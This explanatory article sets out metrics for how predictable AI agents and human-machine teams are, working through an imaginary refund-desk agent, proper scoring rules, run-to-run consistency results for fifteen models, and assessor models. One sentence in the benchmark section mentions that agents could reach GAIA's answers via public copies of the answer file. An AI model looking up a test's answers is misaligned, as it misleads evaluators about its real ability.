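# Measuring how predictable an AI system or a human-machine team is: the candidate metrics and their limits

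## What it means to call a system or a team predictable

The predictability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the extent to which someone or something can tell in advance what the system will do or how its work will turn out. The idea is older than AI. Meteorologists apply it to the atmosphere, and the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *predictability* ties it to how far one can predict a system's future states from knowledge of its present and past states. In AI, the word appears in debates about weapons, in technical standards and in research on testing, with rather different meanings. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a study of predictability in military AI in September 2020. Its announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), described "significant ambiguity" about what a predictable system is and how anyone could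 measure or enforce a suitable level of predictability.

### A refund desk

An imaginary online shop uses an AI agent, a language model with access to the shop's software, to handle refund requests. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy, then proposes to pay or refuse the refund. A clerk reviews each proposal before the shop pays any refund, and can accept or overrule it.

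Whether an agent is predictable depends on what is being predicted. Suppose an agent handles refund requests for items reported broken on arrival, and it proposes to pay every request under €40 and refuse every request above that. A clerk who has noticed the pattern can forecast every proposal correctly. But she can do little better than guess whether a proposal is right, because that depends on whether the item really arrived broken, and she can learn little about that from the price of the goods.

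A new clerk has not noticed the €40 pattern, so the agent is less predictable to her than to her colleague. When the finance department tries in October to predict December's total refunds, it has to account for customers who have not yet bought anything and perhaps for a new version of the agent. A forecasting rule that worked on ordinary weekdays may fail on a sale weekend, when the shop sells unfamiliar goods and attracts more fraud.

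So the word is incomplete until four things stand beside it: the target (what someone forecasts), the predictor (who or what makes the forecast), the horizon (how far ahead of the event) and the conditions. Predictability is then how well a stated predictor can forecast a stated target, at a stated horizon and under stated conditions. The refund desk alone gives rise to many such combinations:

| Target | Predictor | Horizon | Conditions |
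|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposal on one request | The clerk | Seconds before she opens it | Ordinary weekday requests |
| Whether that proposal fits the policy | A separate model trained on past cases | Before the agent runs | Ordinary weekday requests |
| Whether the desk's final decision is right | The shop's auditor | After the proposal, before the clerk's review | Requests above €200 |
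| Total refunds paid | The finance department | Two months | Holiday season, new agent version |

A seller who advertises a "95% predictable" agent without filling in such a row could have picked the easiest one.

### Definitions from arms control and standards

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), the UNIDIR study, separates three kinds of predictability, which differ mainly in what is being predicted. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability concerns the system's individual actions, and predictability of effects concerns the results of those actions. At the refund desk, the technical question is whether an agent that decided 94% of test requests correctly will do as well on real ones. The operational question is whether it will refuse a particular request. The question about effects is whether a refused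 customer will, for example, drop the matter or ask her bank to reverse the payment.

A system can be predictable in one of these three senses but not in another. An agent might match its tested rate of 94% exactly every month, while nobody can tell which requests will make up the other 6%. UNIDIR described a similar problem for military systems when it presented a later report by Holland Michel, on data. It said that autonomous systems may not perform in the field as they did in testing, and that some of their failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Holland Michel calls these failures "known unknowns". A commander can be nearly certain that a failure will happen at some point without being able to forecast when or how.

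In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's findings for the governments that negotiate over such weapons, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) wrote that predictability and understandability are not "static or universally measurable qualities". Their reason is that how far operators can anticipate a system depends on the operators' capacity to understand it and on the environment around it. A metric could therefore still describe a machine, a predictor and a setting together, but not the machine alone. The institute's 2020 study proposed standardized metrics, according to the summary *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*.

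In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a civilian standard that gives the field a common vocabulary. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989) defines predictability as a "property of an AI system that enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output", as reproduced in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*. The definition was adapted from a 2019 technical report, where the assumptions were those of individuals, owners and operators about personal data and its processing.

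The ISO definition usefully includes a person whose assumptions can turn out to be wrong, but it provides little basis for measurement. It covers only the output, so it leaves out the refund desk's final decision and the effects of that decision. The person predicting can be any stakeholder, from the engineer who built the agent to a customer who has never heard of it. The definition also doesn't specify how far ahead to predict, under what conditions, or on what scale to measure predictability, so there is no way to determine whether the shop meets it.

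Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) came closer to a testable statement in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*. They defined predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and fixed the horizon at the moment of deployment. They also stressed that correct outcomes can be unpredictable as well as incorrect ones. For example, if the shop's policy has no cap on repeat refunds and the agent pays the same customer eleven times, every payment follows the rules, even though the shop did not expect the agent to do this.

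### Unpredictability as the best achievable score

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) turns the idea into a formula. Its target is *validity*, meaning any measurable indicator of how good an outcome is, such as correctness, safety or energy use. The simplest form of the definition has five steps.

1. Describe each case by an instance $i$ (the refund request), a system $s$ (the agent) and a user $u$ (the clerk). The cases come from a distribution $\mathcal{E}$, which is the mix of requests, agents and people that the desk actually sees.
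2. Record the validity $v$ of each outcome, for example 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The true chance of each value, given the case, is $p(V \mid i,s,u)$.
3. Fix a family of predictors $\mathcal{F}_b$. It contains every forecasting method of a certain type that stays within a budget $b$ of computing power, memory, time, data or parameters.
4. Let each predictor state its own probabilities, $\hat{p}(V \mid i,s,u)$, and use a scoring function $S$ to compare them with what happened. Lower scores are better.
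5. Average the score over all the cases, and take the predictor with the lowest average.

In symbols, let $L(\hat{p})$ be the expected score of a single predictor, that is, its average over the cases that $\mathcal{E}$ supplies and the outcomes that follow. The unpredictability $\mathbb{Q}$ is the smallest such average in the family:

$$L(\hat{p})=\text{average of }S\big(\hat{p}(V\mid i,s,u),\,v\big),\qquad \mathbb{Q}=\min_{\hat{p}\in\mathcal{F}_b}L(\hat{p})$$

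The measure is the lowest expected score that any predictor in a fixed family can reach within a fixed budget. In the general version, the predictor uses the whole history up to time $t$ (all earlier instances, systems, users, outputs and results) instead of a single case, and forecasts the validity at time $t+h$, where $h$ is the horizon. The horizon is close to zero for a filter that predicts whether a prompt will draw forbidden content out of a model, and large for a software firm that wants to know how many working hours an AI assistant will save over the next six months.

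Zhou and colleagues illustrate the role of the family of predictors with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5%, but they fail in different conditions. Car A does worse as the road gets more winding, so a simple logistic curve can forecast its results well from windingness alone. The same is true of car B and fog. Forecasting cars C and D requires both inputs. Cars E and F fail in ways that no curve of this kind captures, and their failures may have no pattern at all. The six cars are equal on average, but a passenger deciding whether to set out in fog needs to know how fog affects the car.

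$\mathbb{Q}$ can therefore fall even if the system doesn't change. If the predictor gains a fog sensor or a better method, car C becomes more predictable. Zhou and colleagues accept this because some things look unpredictable only until somebody finds the pattern. But the result then depends heavily on the choice of family, and different purposes call for different choices. For the clerk, the family that matters is the set of rules she can apply in her head. For legal liability, Zhou and colleagues argue, the question is whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm, so the family is far larger.

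In practice, nobody can try every predictor in the family, so an evaluator can report only the score of the best one found so far. Because the true figure is the minimum over the whole family, the measured figure is an upper limit on it, apart from sampling error. A high figure may mean that the agent is erratic or that nobody has searched hard enough for a better predictor.

Zhou and colleagues use the formula to forecast whether the outcome will be good, not what the system will do. For example, anyone can forecast that a pocket calculator will multiply two nine-digit numbers correctly, but hardly anyone can forecast the digits. They regard this as an advantage, since people often use AI for outputs they could not have produced themselves. A clerk deciding which proposals to check does need the chance of an error, but a colleague who has to set aside cash for the day's payments needs to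 forecast whether the system will pay or refuse. An evaluator could put "pay or refuse" in the place of $V$, but the result would measure something different and need a different label.

### Scoring a forecast: the Brier and logarithmic scores

Two common choices for the scoring function $S$ apply to outcomes that either happen or do not. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts. If the clerk gives a proposal an 80% chance of being right, she scores $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ if it is right and $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$ if it is wrong. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores about 0.22 if the proposal is right and 1.61 if it is wrong.

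Zhou and colleagues work through a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecaster knows the bias and says 70% before every toss. Seven times in ten her Brier score is $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$, and three times in ten it is $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$, so the average is

$$0.7\times 0.09+0.3\times 0.49=0.21.$$

Her log loss is $-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3)\approx 0.61$. Neither figure is zero, and no amount of computing power will bring either of them down, because the remaining uncertainty lies in the coin. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The same arithmetic for other forecasts shows how the two scores treat mistakes:

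| Stated chance of heads | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% (the true chance) | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

Both columns reach their lowest value at the true probability. Scores with this property are called *proper*. Zhou and colleagues recommend them because a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one she believes. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$. The first term comes from the coin's randomness, and the second comes from the forecaster's error, which is zero only when $q = p$.

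The Brier score and the log loss treat overconfidence differently. For this coin, which has a 70% chance of heads, the Brier score rates forecasts of 90% and 50% as equally bad because both miss by 20 points. The log loss rates the 90% forecast as worse, and if a forecaster claims heads is certain, the loss becomes infinite at the first tail. An evaluator most worried about confident mistakes therefore has a reason to prefer the log loss, but one such mistake can dominate the average of ten thousand sensible forecasts. The Brier score limits this effect because a single forecast can never score above 1.

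Both scores also compress differences in a way that misleads newcomers. Complete knowledge of the coin's bias lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21 and no further. A gap of 0.04 looks like nothing, and here it is everything there was to know. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, heads and tails, which doubles every Brier score. Zhou and colleagues halve that sum, and the figures here follow them.)

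### Accuracy, reliability, determinism and explainability

Accuracy is how often a system is right, and two equally accurate systems can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose two refund agents are each right on 90% of requests. The first gets every foreign-currency order wrong and everything else right, while the second makes its errors at random. A clerk who can see each order's currency can forecast perfectly whether the first agent will be right, for a Brier score of 0. For the second, her best forecast is a 90% chance of being right on every request, which gives an expected Brier score of $0.9\times 0.1=0.09$. She would much rather work with the first agent, because she knows which tenth of the requests to check.

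An agent that is wrong on every request is perfectly predictable, so the formula gives $\mathbb{Q}=0$, just as it does for an agent that never errs. In a pay-or-refuse decision, the clerk could still use this agent by doing the opposite of what it proposes. Most tasks have no such opposite. For example, a delivery robot that loses every parcel is predictable but useless. So a low score doesn't show on its own that an agent is useful. Even a forecaster who knows only the agent's overall success rate gets a Brier score of about 0.01, whether the agent is right or wrong 99% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat choosing a system as a trade-off between low unpredictability and high expected validity.

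The vocabulary that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The always-wrong agent is consistent and predictable but not reliable, because nobody intended its results. A system is less likely to be reliable without being predictable, since anyone can forecast good results from a system that reliably gives them. Calling a system reliable leaves the same details to be specified as calling it predictable. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that one should ask whether a system is reliable for a particular task when a particular user operates it, not whether it is reliable in general. A system that does not maintain its performance in all circumstances is not robust, but it can still be useful if people can anticipate its validity envelope, the conditions in which good results are both expected and forecast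 with small error.

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and starting state, but it can still be hard to predict. *Predictability*, an undated essay on real-time computing, criticizes engineers who treat the two words as synonyms and places determinism at the maximum end of a scale of predictability. That holds for a predictor with unlimited means, and in the formal definition, too, unpredictability drops to zero if the ecosystem is deterministic and the family contains every computable function. Actual predictors are weaker. The equations of a chaotic system can be fully deterministic while tiny errors in the measured starting point grow until the forecast is useless. A refund agent with all randomness switched off might still change its decision from "pay" to "refuse" when a customer writes "damaged" instead of "broken", and the clerk would have no way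 of knowing that it would.

Randomness reduces predictability less when the target is an aggregate. Suppose the agent picks 5% of requests at random for an extra check. Nobody can predict whether it will pick the next request, but over 10,000 requests it will make about 500 extra checks, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the manager can plan her staffing.

Explainability differs from predictability mainly in timing. The ISO/IEC vocabulary describes it as the property of expressing the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand, to answer the question "Why?", which people usually ask after the event. Zhou and colleagues ask whether anyone could have anticipated a robot's failure to deliver a parcel, which a good explanation afterwards does not settle. They add that a language model can imitate a human-sounding explanation without giving the actual one, whereas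 anyone can observe success or failure. The refund agent could explain every refusal clearly and still leave the clerk unable to guess the next one. If it refused every order from one particular warehouse without explanation, she could easily forecast those refusals even though nobody had worked out the reason.

### From the agent to the team

So far the clerk has mostly been a forecaster, but her own behaviour is also something to forecast, because the customer receives the desk's decision rather than the agent's proposal. Taddeo and colleagues recommended that the governance of AI in national security centre on such human-machine teams rather than on AI systems alone. The formal definition accounts for this by including the user $u$, whose behaviour helps determine the outcome.

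A team's predictability does not follow from that of its agent. Suppose the earlier agent, which gets every foreign-currency order wrong, works with a clerk, and these orders are 10% of the total. The clerk catches half of the errors, with no pattern visible in the orders themselves, and leaves all other proposals alone. The desk is now right on 95% of requests, where the agent alone was right on 90%. An auditor who sees only the order could forecast the agent's results perfectly, but not the desk's. For each foreign-currency order, her best forecast is now a 50% chance that the desk gets it right, which gives her a Brier score of 0.25 on a tenth of the cases, or 0.025 overall. The clerk's review has made the work more accurate but less predictable. If the auditor then learns that the clerk checks foreign-currency orders only in the mornings, and always catches the errors when she does, the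 score returns to zero, though neither the clerk nor the agent has changed.

A team also involves forecasts that a lone system does not. The clerk has to anticipate the agent to know where to look. The agent, or whoever configures it, may have to anticipate, for instance, whether the clerk will read a long justification or skip it. The shop has to anticipate what the two will do together. Each forecast has its own target, predictor, horizon and conditions, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the others.

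## Repeating the task: how much the system's behaviour varies

An evaluator can learn something about the refund agent's predictability without a forecaster by giving it the same request several times and comparing the results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an airline's agent that gets the same question under the same policy five times, approving the refund three times and refusing it twice. Even someone who knew everything about the request could not say which answer the next customer would get. An agent's consistency is how similar its results and actions are across such repeats.

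### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a score for every candidate token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should always give the same output.

The output still varies sometimes, and Rabanser and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. The order can depend on how many other users' requests the provider's server is processing in the same batch, and on how the chip schedules the parallel parts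 of a calculation. These differences are tiny and matter only when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. But a model chooses each new token based on the text it has already written, so one changed word can lead an agent to run a different database query and reach a different decision.

An agent's surroundings also vary, since websites change and customers phrase their replies differently. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. Rabanser and colleagues ran these models on the providers' default settings, so the variation they measured in them may include the models' random choice of words.

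### Scoring repeated success and failure

Suppose an evaluator runs each task $K$ times and records $\hat{p}$, the share of its runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}}=\text{average over all tasks of }(2\hat{p}-1)^2.$$

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p=0.5$. Dividing the variance by this peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1-4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The airline agent that approves three refunds in five scores 0.04.

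This number limits how well a forecaster can do without information about the particular run. Even a forecaster who knows the true success rate $p$ of every task has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$ on each one, as with the biased coin. The average over the tasks is $(1-C_{\text{out}})/4$, if $C_{\text{out}}$ uses the true rates.

Two other measures use the same runs. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, which Rabanser and colleagues credit to the makers of the benchmark τ-bench, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a task with success rate $p$ and independent runs,

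$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=p^k,$$

and the evaluator averages over tasks. If $c$ of $n$ recorded runs succeeded, she can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Four successes in five give a pass^2 of 6/10. Squaring 0.8 would give 0.64, which is too high on average.

Two refund agents can both be right 80% of the time in different ways. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of being right on each request, while a fixed agent always gets the same 80% of requests right and the same 20% wrong.

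| | Erratic agent | Fixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Best Brier score for a forecaster who knows every task's success rate | 0.16 | 0 |

The row that matters depends on the use. A programmer who can test five attempts and keep the one that works would choose the erratic agent, while a shop that wants five customers with the same claim to get the same correct answer would choose the fixed one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting all-of-$k$ measures like this because average accuracy measures capability but not how dependably a system performs across repeated demands. However, pass^k mixes consistency with success, so an agent that is wrong on every run has a pass^k of 0 even though its outcome consistency is 1.

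### Comparing the route and the cost

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. This matters to an auditor who has to follow the steps, and to anyone trying to forecast the agent's next action. Rabanser and colleagues compare routes in two ways.

For action frequencies, they work out what share of a run's actions belongs to each type, such as reading an order or sending a message. They then measure the gap between two runs, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each run with the average of the pair, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

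$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a P_a\log_2\frac{P_a}{M_a}+\tfrac12\sum_a Q_a\log_2\frac{Q_a}{M_a}.$$

The divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms, and the consistency score is 1 minus its average over all pairs of runs. For action order, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other (the Levenshtein or edit distance), divide by the length of the longer sequence, and again subtract the average from 1.

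On one run, the refund agent might read the order, then the policy, and then make a proposal. On another it might read the policy first, and on a third it might skip the policy.

| Pair of runs | Frequency score | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Order, policy, proposal / policy, order, proposal | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Order, policy, proposal / order, proposal | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The swap does not change the frequencies, but it counts as two edits out of three. The skipped policy check counts as only one edit, though a manager would worry about it far more. Neither score reflects how much an action matters.

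Small choices in the formula also change the score. Princeton's *Methodology*, which documents the software behind the study, uses the square root of the divergence, which lowers the score for the skipped policy check from 0.81 to 0.56. It also compares only successful runs, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons. An evaluator who quotes a trajectory score has to say which version they used.

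Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls to outside software. For each resource, the evaluator divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV), then averages the CVs over resources and takes $C_{\text{res}}=\exp(-\overline{\text{CV}})$. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. The two CVs are 0.96 and 0.88, and the score is about 0.40. The score looks moderate despite the fifty-fold difference in token use because the CV of two runs can never exceed 1, so no pair of runs can score below 0.37. For financial planning, the range of costs is more useful than this score.

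### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. An agent passes a task if its short answer matches the reference. They also used τ-bench's simulated conversations with airline customers, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, and passes if the database ends in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. The protocol called for five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

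Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains a mistake in how the study's preprint calculated outcome consistency. The old formula divided one estimate of the variance by another that was smaller whenever the runs disagreed. This made the score negative, and the software rounded it up to zero. A task with four successes in five therefore scored the same as an even split. The final version uses $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. The group also closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers during the test, including copies of the answer file on public websites.

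With the corrected formula, outcome consistency across the 15 agents ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. Resource consistency ranges from 0.68 to 0.81. Resource use was especially variable on GAIA, where most models' costs also became less steady as the tasks got harder. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Many of the larger models are also reasoning models, whose default settings may play a part.

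All 15 agents scored higher on action frequencies (0.77 to 0.90) than on action order (0.58 to 0.78). The Princeton group calls this a "what but not when" pattern and reads it as a sign of unstable planning. Part of the gap comes from the paper's formula, under which a pair of runs can never have a lower frequency score than order score, because reordering actions changes their sequence but not their frequencies. With the square-root version, either score could be higher, as the skipped policy check shows, so higher frequency scores in all 15 agents would be better evidence about planning.

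Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present all their metrics as independent of it. An agent with average success $a$ cannot score below $(2a-1)^2$, so the minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%, however randomly the failures are distributed. The published scores fit this pattern. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, has 50.3% accuracy, while the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80.

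### What a few runs can establish

Five runs per task flatter an erratic agent. If the true success rate is $p$, the expected score from $K$ runs is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

A task with a true rate of 0.5 should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five results can never split evenly and are sometimes all the same. The erratic refund agent would likewise average 0.49 instead of 0.36.

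The actual number of runs may have been smaller still. On τ-bench, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* entry gives an accuracy of 20.5% and its *GPT-5.2* entry gives 60.3%. These match 16 and 47 successes out of 78, the total for three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would total 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to either figure. Princeton's *Agent* entry for GPT-5.5 includes an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 out of 78. The consistency scores also fit three runs. With three runs, a task scores 1 if the runs agree and 0.11 if they don't, so GPT-5.2's score of 0.795 means that the runs disagreed on 6 of the 26 tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku's 0.761 means that they disagreed on 7.

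With three runs, the coin-toss task averages 0.33. An evaluator can remove the bias by multiplying the shortfall from 1 by $K/(K-1)$. GPT-5.2's score then drops from 0.795 to 0.69, and the best expected Brier score for someone who knows each task's success rate rises from 0.05 to about 0.08. The Princeton group chose the uncorrected variance because they wanted to describe the runs they observed, not estimate a hypothetical population of runs. That is reasonable for a record of an experiment, but a clerk who wants to know what the agent will do next needs an estimate for that population.

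If a failure never occurred in the sample, no statistical correction can detect it. An agent that fails a task once in fifty attempts on average will pass all five runs of a five-run test about 90% of the time, and will then look perfectly consistent.

### New wording, faults and formats

Real requests seldom repeat word for word, so Rabanser and colleagues also changed the conditions and divided the new accuracy by the original one:

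$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{original accuracy}},\,1\right).$$

| Change | How the experimenters made it | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases per task, with typos, abbreviations and fragments | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Faults | Each tool call had a 20% chance of a timeout, server error or similar | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Formats | Renamed data fields, new date and time formats, an extra layer around the data | 0.82 | 1.00 |

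Eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 under faults. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but do worse when an instruction is rephrased, but the fault test was easy. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail for 10.5% of faulty calls, so only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. On a task with ten calls, the agent would see no errors about four times in five. If the experiments ran this way, the high scores are weak evidence that agents cope with broken tools.

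The wording test has a different weakness, because a paraphrase can change the difficulty of the task. One GAIA example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and then asks for the population of Paris, which does two steps of the reasoning for the agent. Even so, the models differed more in how they handled rewording than in how they handled faults or format changes. Rewording caused larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench for several models, probably because an airline agent has only a few valid moves, whereas an agent searching the web can take a completely different approach.

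The ratio can hide the effect that a forecaster cares about. Suppose the refund agent handles ten requests and gets the third and seventh wrong. After a rewording, it gets those two right and the first and ninth wrong. Accuracy is 80% both times and $R=1$, although four of the ten results have changed. An evaluator can catch this by comparing results task by task, with repeated runs under both wordings to separate the effect of the rewording from ordinary variation. A smaller problem is that the cap at 1 removes chance gains but not chance losses, so an agent that the change does not affect will still average slightly below 1.

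Changes can also combine, and an agent that copes with either a vague customer or a slow database may not cope with both at once. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) proposes reporting a surface $R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)$ instead of separate scores, where $k$ is the number of repeated runs, $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the change to the task and $\lambda$ is the level of faults.

### The share of error due to variance

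Outcome consistency cannot distinguish an agent that makes the same mistake every time from one that makes a new mistake every time, because both fail on every run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a measure that can. They split a model's error on each question into bias, the gap between its average answer and the right one, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. *Incoherence* is the share that comes from variance, summed over questions $i$:

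$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\left(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\right)}.$$

For right-or-wrong results scored with squared error, a task with success rate $p$ has a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$, which add up to $1-p$. The erratic refund agent therefore has an incoherence of $0.16/0.20=0.8$, and the fixed agent has an incoherence of 0. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the logarithmic score, and report that squared error gives similar results.

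They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally took at least 30 samples per question, so the small-sample problem is far milder than with three or five.

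Incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split each question's runs at their median length. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

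A system can have high incoherence and still be easy to predict. An agent that is right 99% of the time on every task has an incoherence of 0.99, because nearly all of its small error is random, and an outcome consistency of 0.96. A larger model can therefore become both more incoherent and easier to forecast, if its total error shrinks enough. Incoherence is more useful for choosing a remedy. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 samples and found that the variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias did not change. Similarly, a majority vote over five independent runs would raise the erratic refund agent from 80% to 94% correct but would not improve the fixed one. The shop would have to take the vote before it paid the refund, since many actions cannot be undone.

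### Steady errors and useful variety

Claude 3 Haiku failed about four in five of its τ-bench attempts, yet its outcome consistency of 0.761 is close to GPT-5.2's 0.795. When the wording of tasks changed, it had a perfect ratio of 1.000, against 0.872 for GPT-5.2, which succeeded three times as often. An agent that rarely succeeds has little accuracy to lose when a task is paraphrased. Like the always-wrong refund agent, it is easy to predict but of little use, so a buyer needs to see accuracy alongside these scores.

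Agreement between runs can also hide poor work. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning, even if the answer never changes. A refund agent that approves every valid claim because it has misread the policy would pass a repetition test until it received a claim where the misreading mattered.

Some users want variation. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. They also note that an agent with several routes to a solution may get around an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed routine, and they let evaluators leave trajectory consistency out of the total. At the refund desk, the shop might want the same decision on every repeat, not mind the order in which the agent reads the files, and prefer some variety in the wording of its apologies to customers.

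## Forecasting from outside which tasks will succeed

Repeating old requests shows how consistent the refund agent is, but customers will send new ones. If a clerk could predict which new requests the agent will get wrong, she could handle those herself and leave the rest to the agent. One way to get such predictions is to train a second model, which researchers call an assessor, on the agent's record of successes and failures. The assessor is usually much smaller than the agent.

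### Building an assessor

The shop could build one in four steps.

1. Collect past requests and note for each whether the agent got it right. An overall success rate is not enough, because the assessor learns from individual cases. The agent should not have met these requests in its own training, or its record will look better than its future work.
2. Describe each request by features, such as the price, the currency and the length of the customer's message.
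3. Train a model to turn the features into a probability that the agent will be right. A logistic curve will do, or a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees.
4. Score the forecasts on requests that played no part in the training.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports the results of one such exercise, with software agents that had competed in navigation tasks at the AnimalAI Olympics. The researchers compared five ways of forecasting whether an agent would complete a task:

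| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The more common result, with certainty | 0.453 |
| The success rate of all agents together | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
| Assessor given the agent's identity and three task features | 0.154 |
| Assessor given the agent's identity and all task features | 0.148 |

The second score follows from the first, because if the more common result fails to occur 45.3% of the time, a constant forecast at the true rate scores $0.453\times 0.547=0.248$. Most of the improvement after that comes from knowing which agent is at work. A team that uses only one agent already knows this, so its fair baseline is 0.176, and the features of the task lower that score by about 16%. The size of the reward, its distance and its position along one axis account for nearly all of that reduction.

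An assessor predicts whether a system will succeed at a task before the system runs. Checking a finished answer is easier, but by then the user has paid for the run, and an autonomous agent may already have sent money. In a 2022 experiment described in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a random forest predicted whether four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model, would correctly convert messy data into a standard format. The researchers rejected every task with a predicted chance of success below 1%. This removed 46% of the failures and only 1.5% of the correct answers, and raised accuracy on the remaining tasks from 55.2% to 69.2%. These figures imply that the researchers rejected about 21% of all tasks. A perfect assessor that rejected the same number would have reached 70.2%, only one percentage point higher.

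### Rejecting the doubtful cases

The accuracy-rejection curve covers every possible threshold, not just 1%. To draw it, an evaluator sorts the cases by forecast, rejects them one at a time starting with the least promising, and calculates the system's accuracy on the remaining cases after each rejection. Suppose the refund agent gets seven of ten requests right. Ordered from the assessor's highest forecast to its lowest, the results are four right, one wrong, two right, one wrong, one right and one wrong.

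| Requests rejected | Right among the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 1 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 3 | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| 4 | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 6 | 4 of 4 | 100% |

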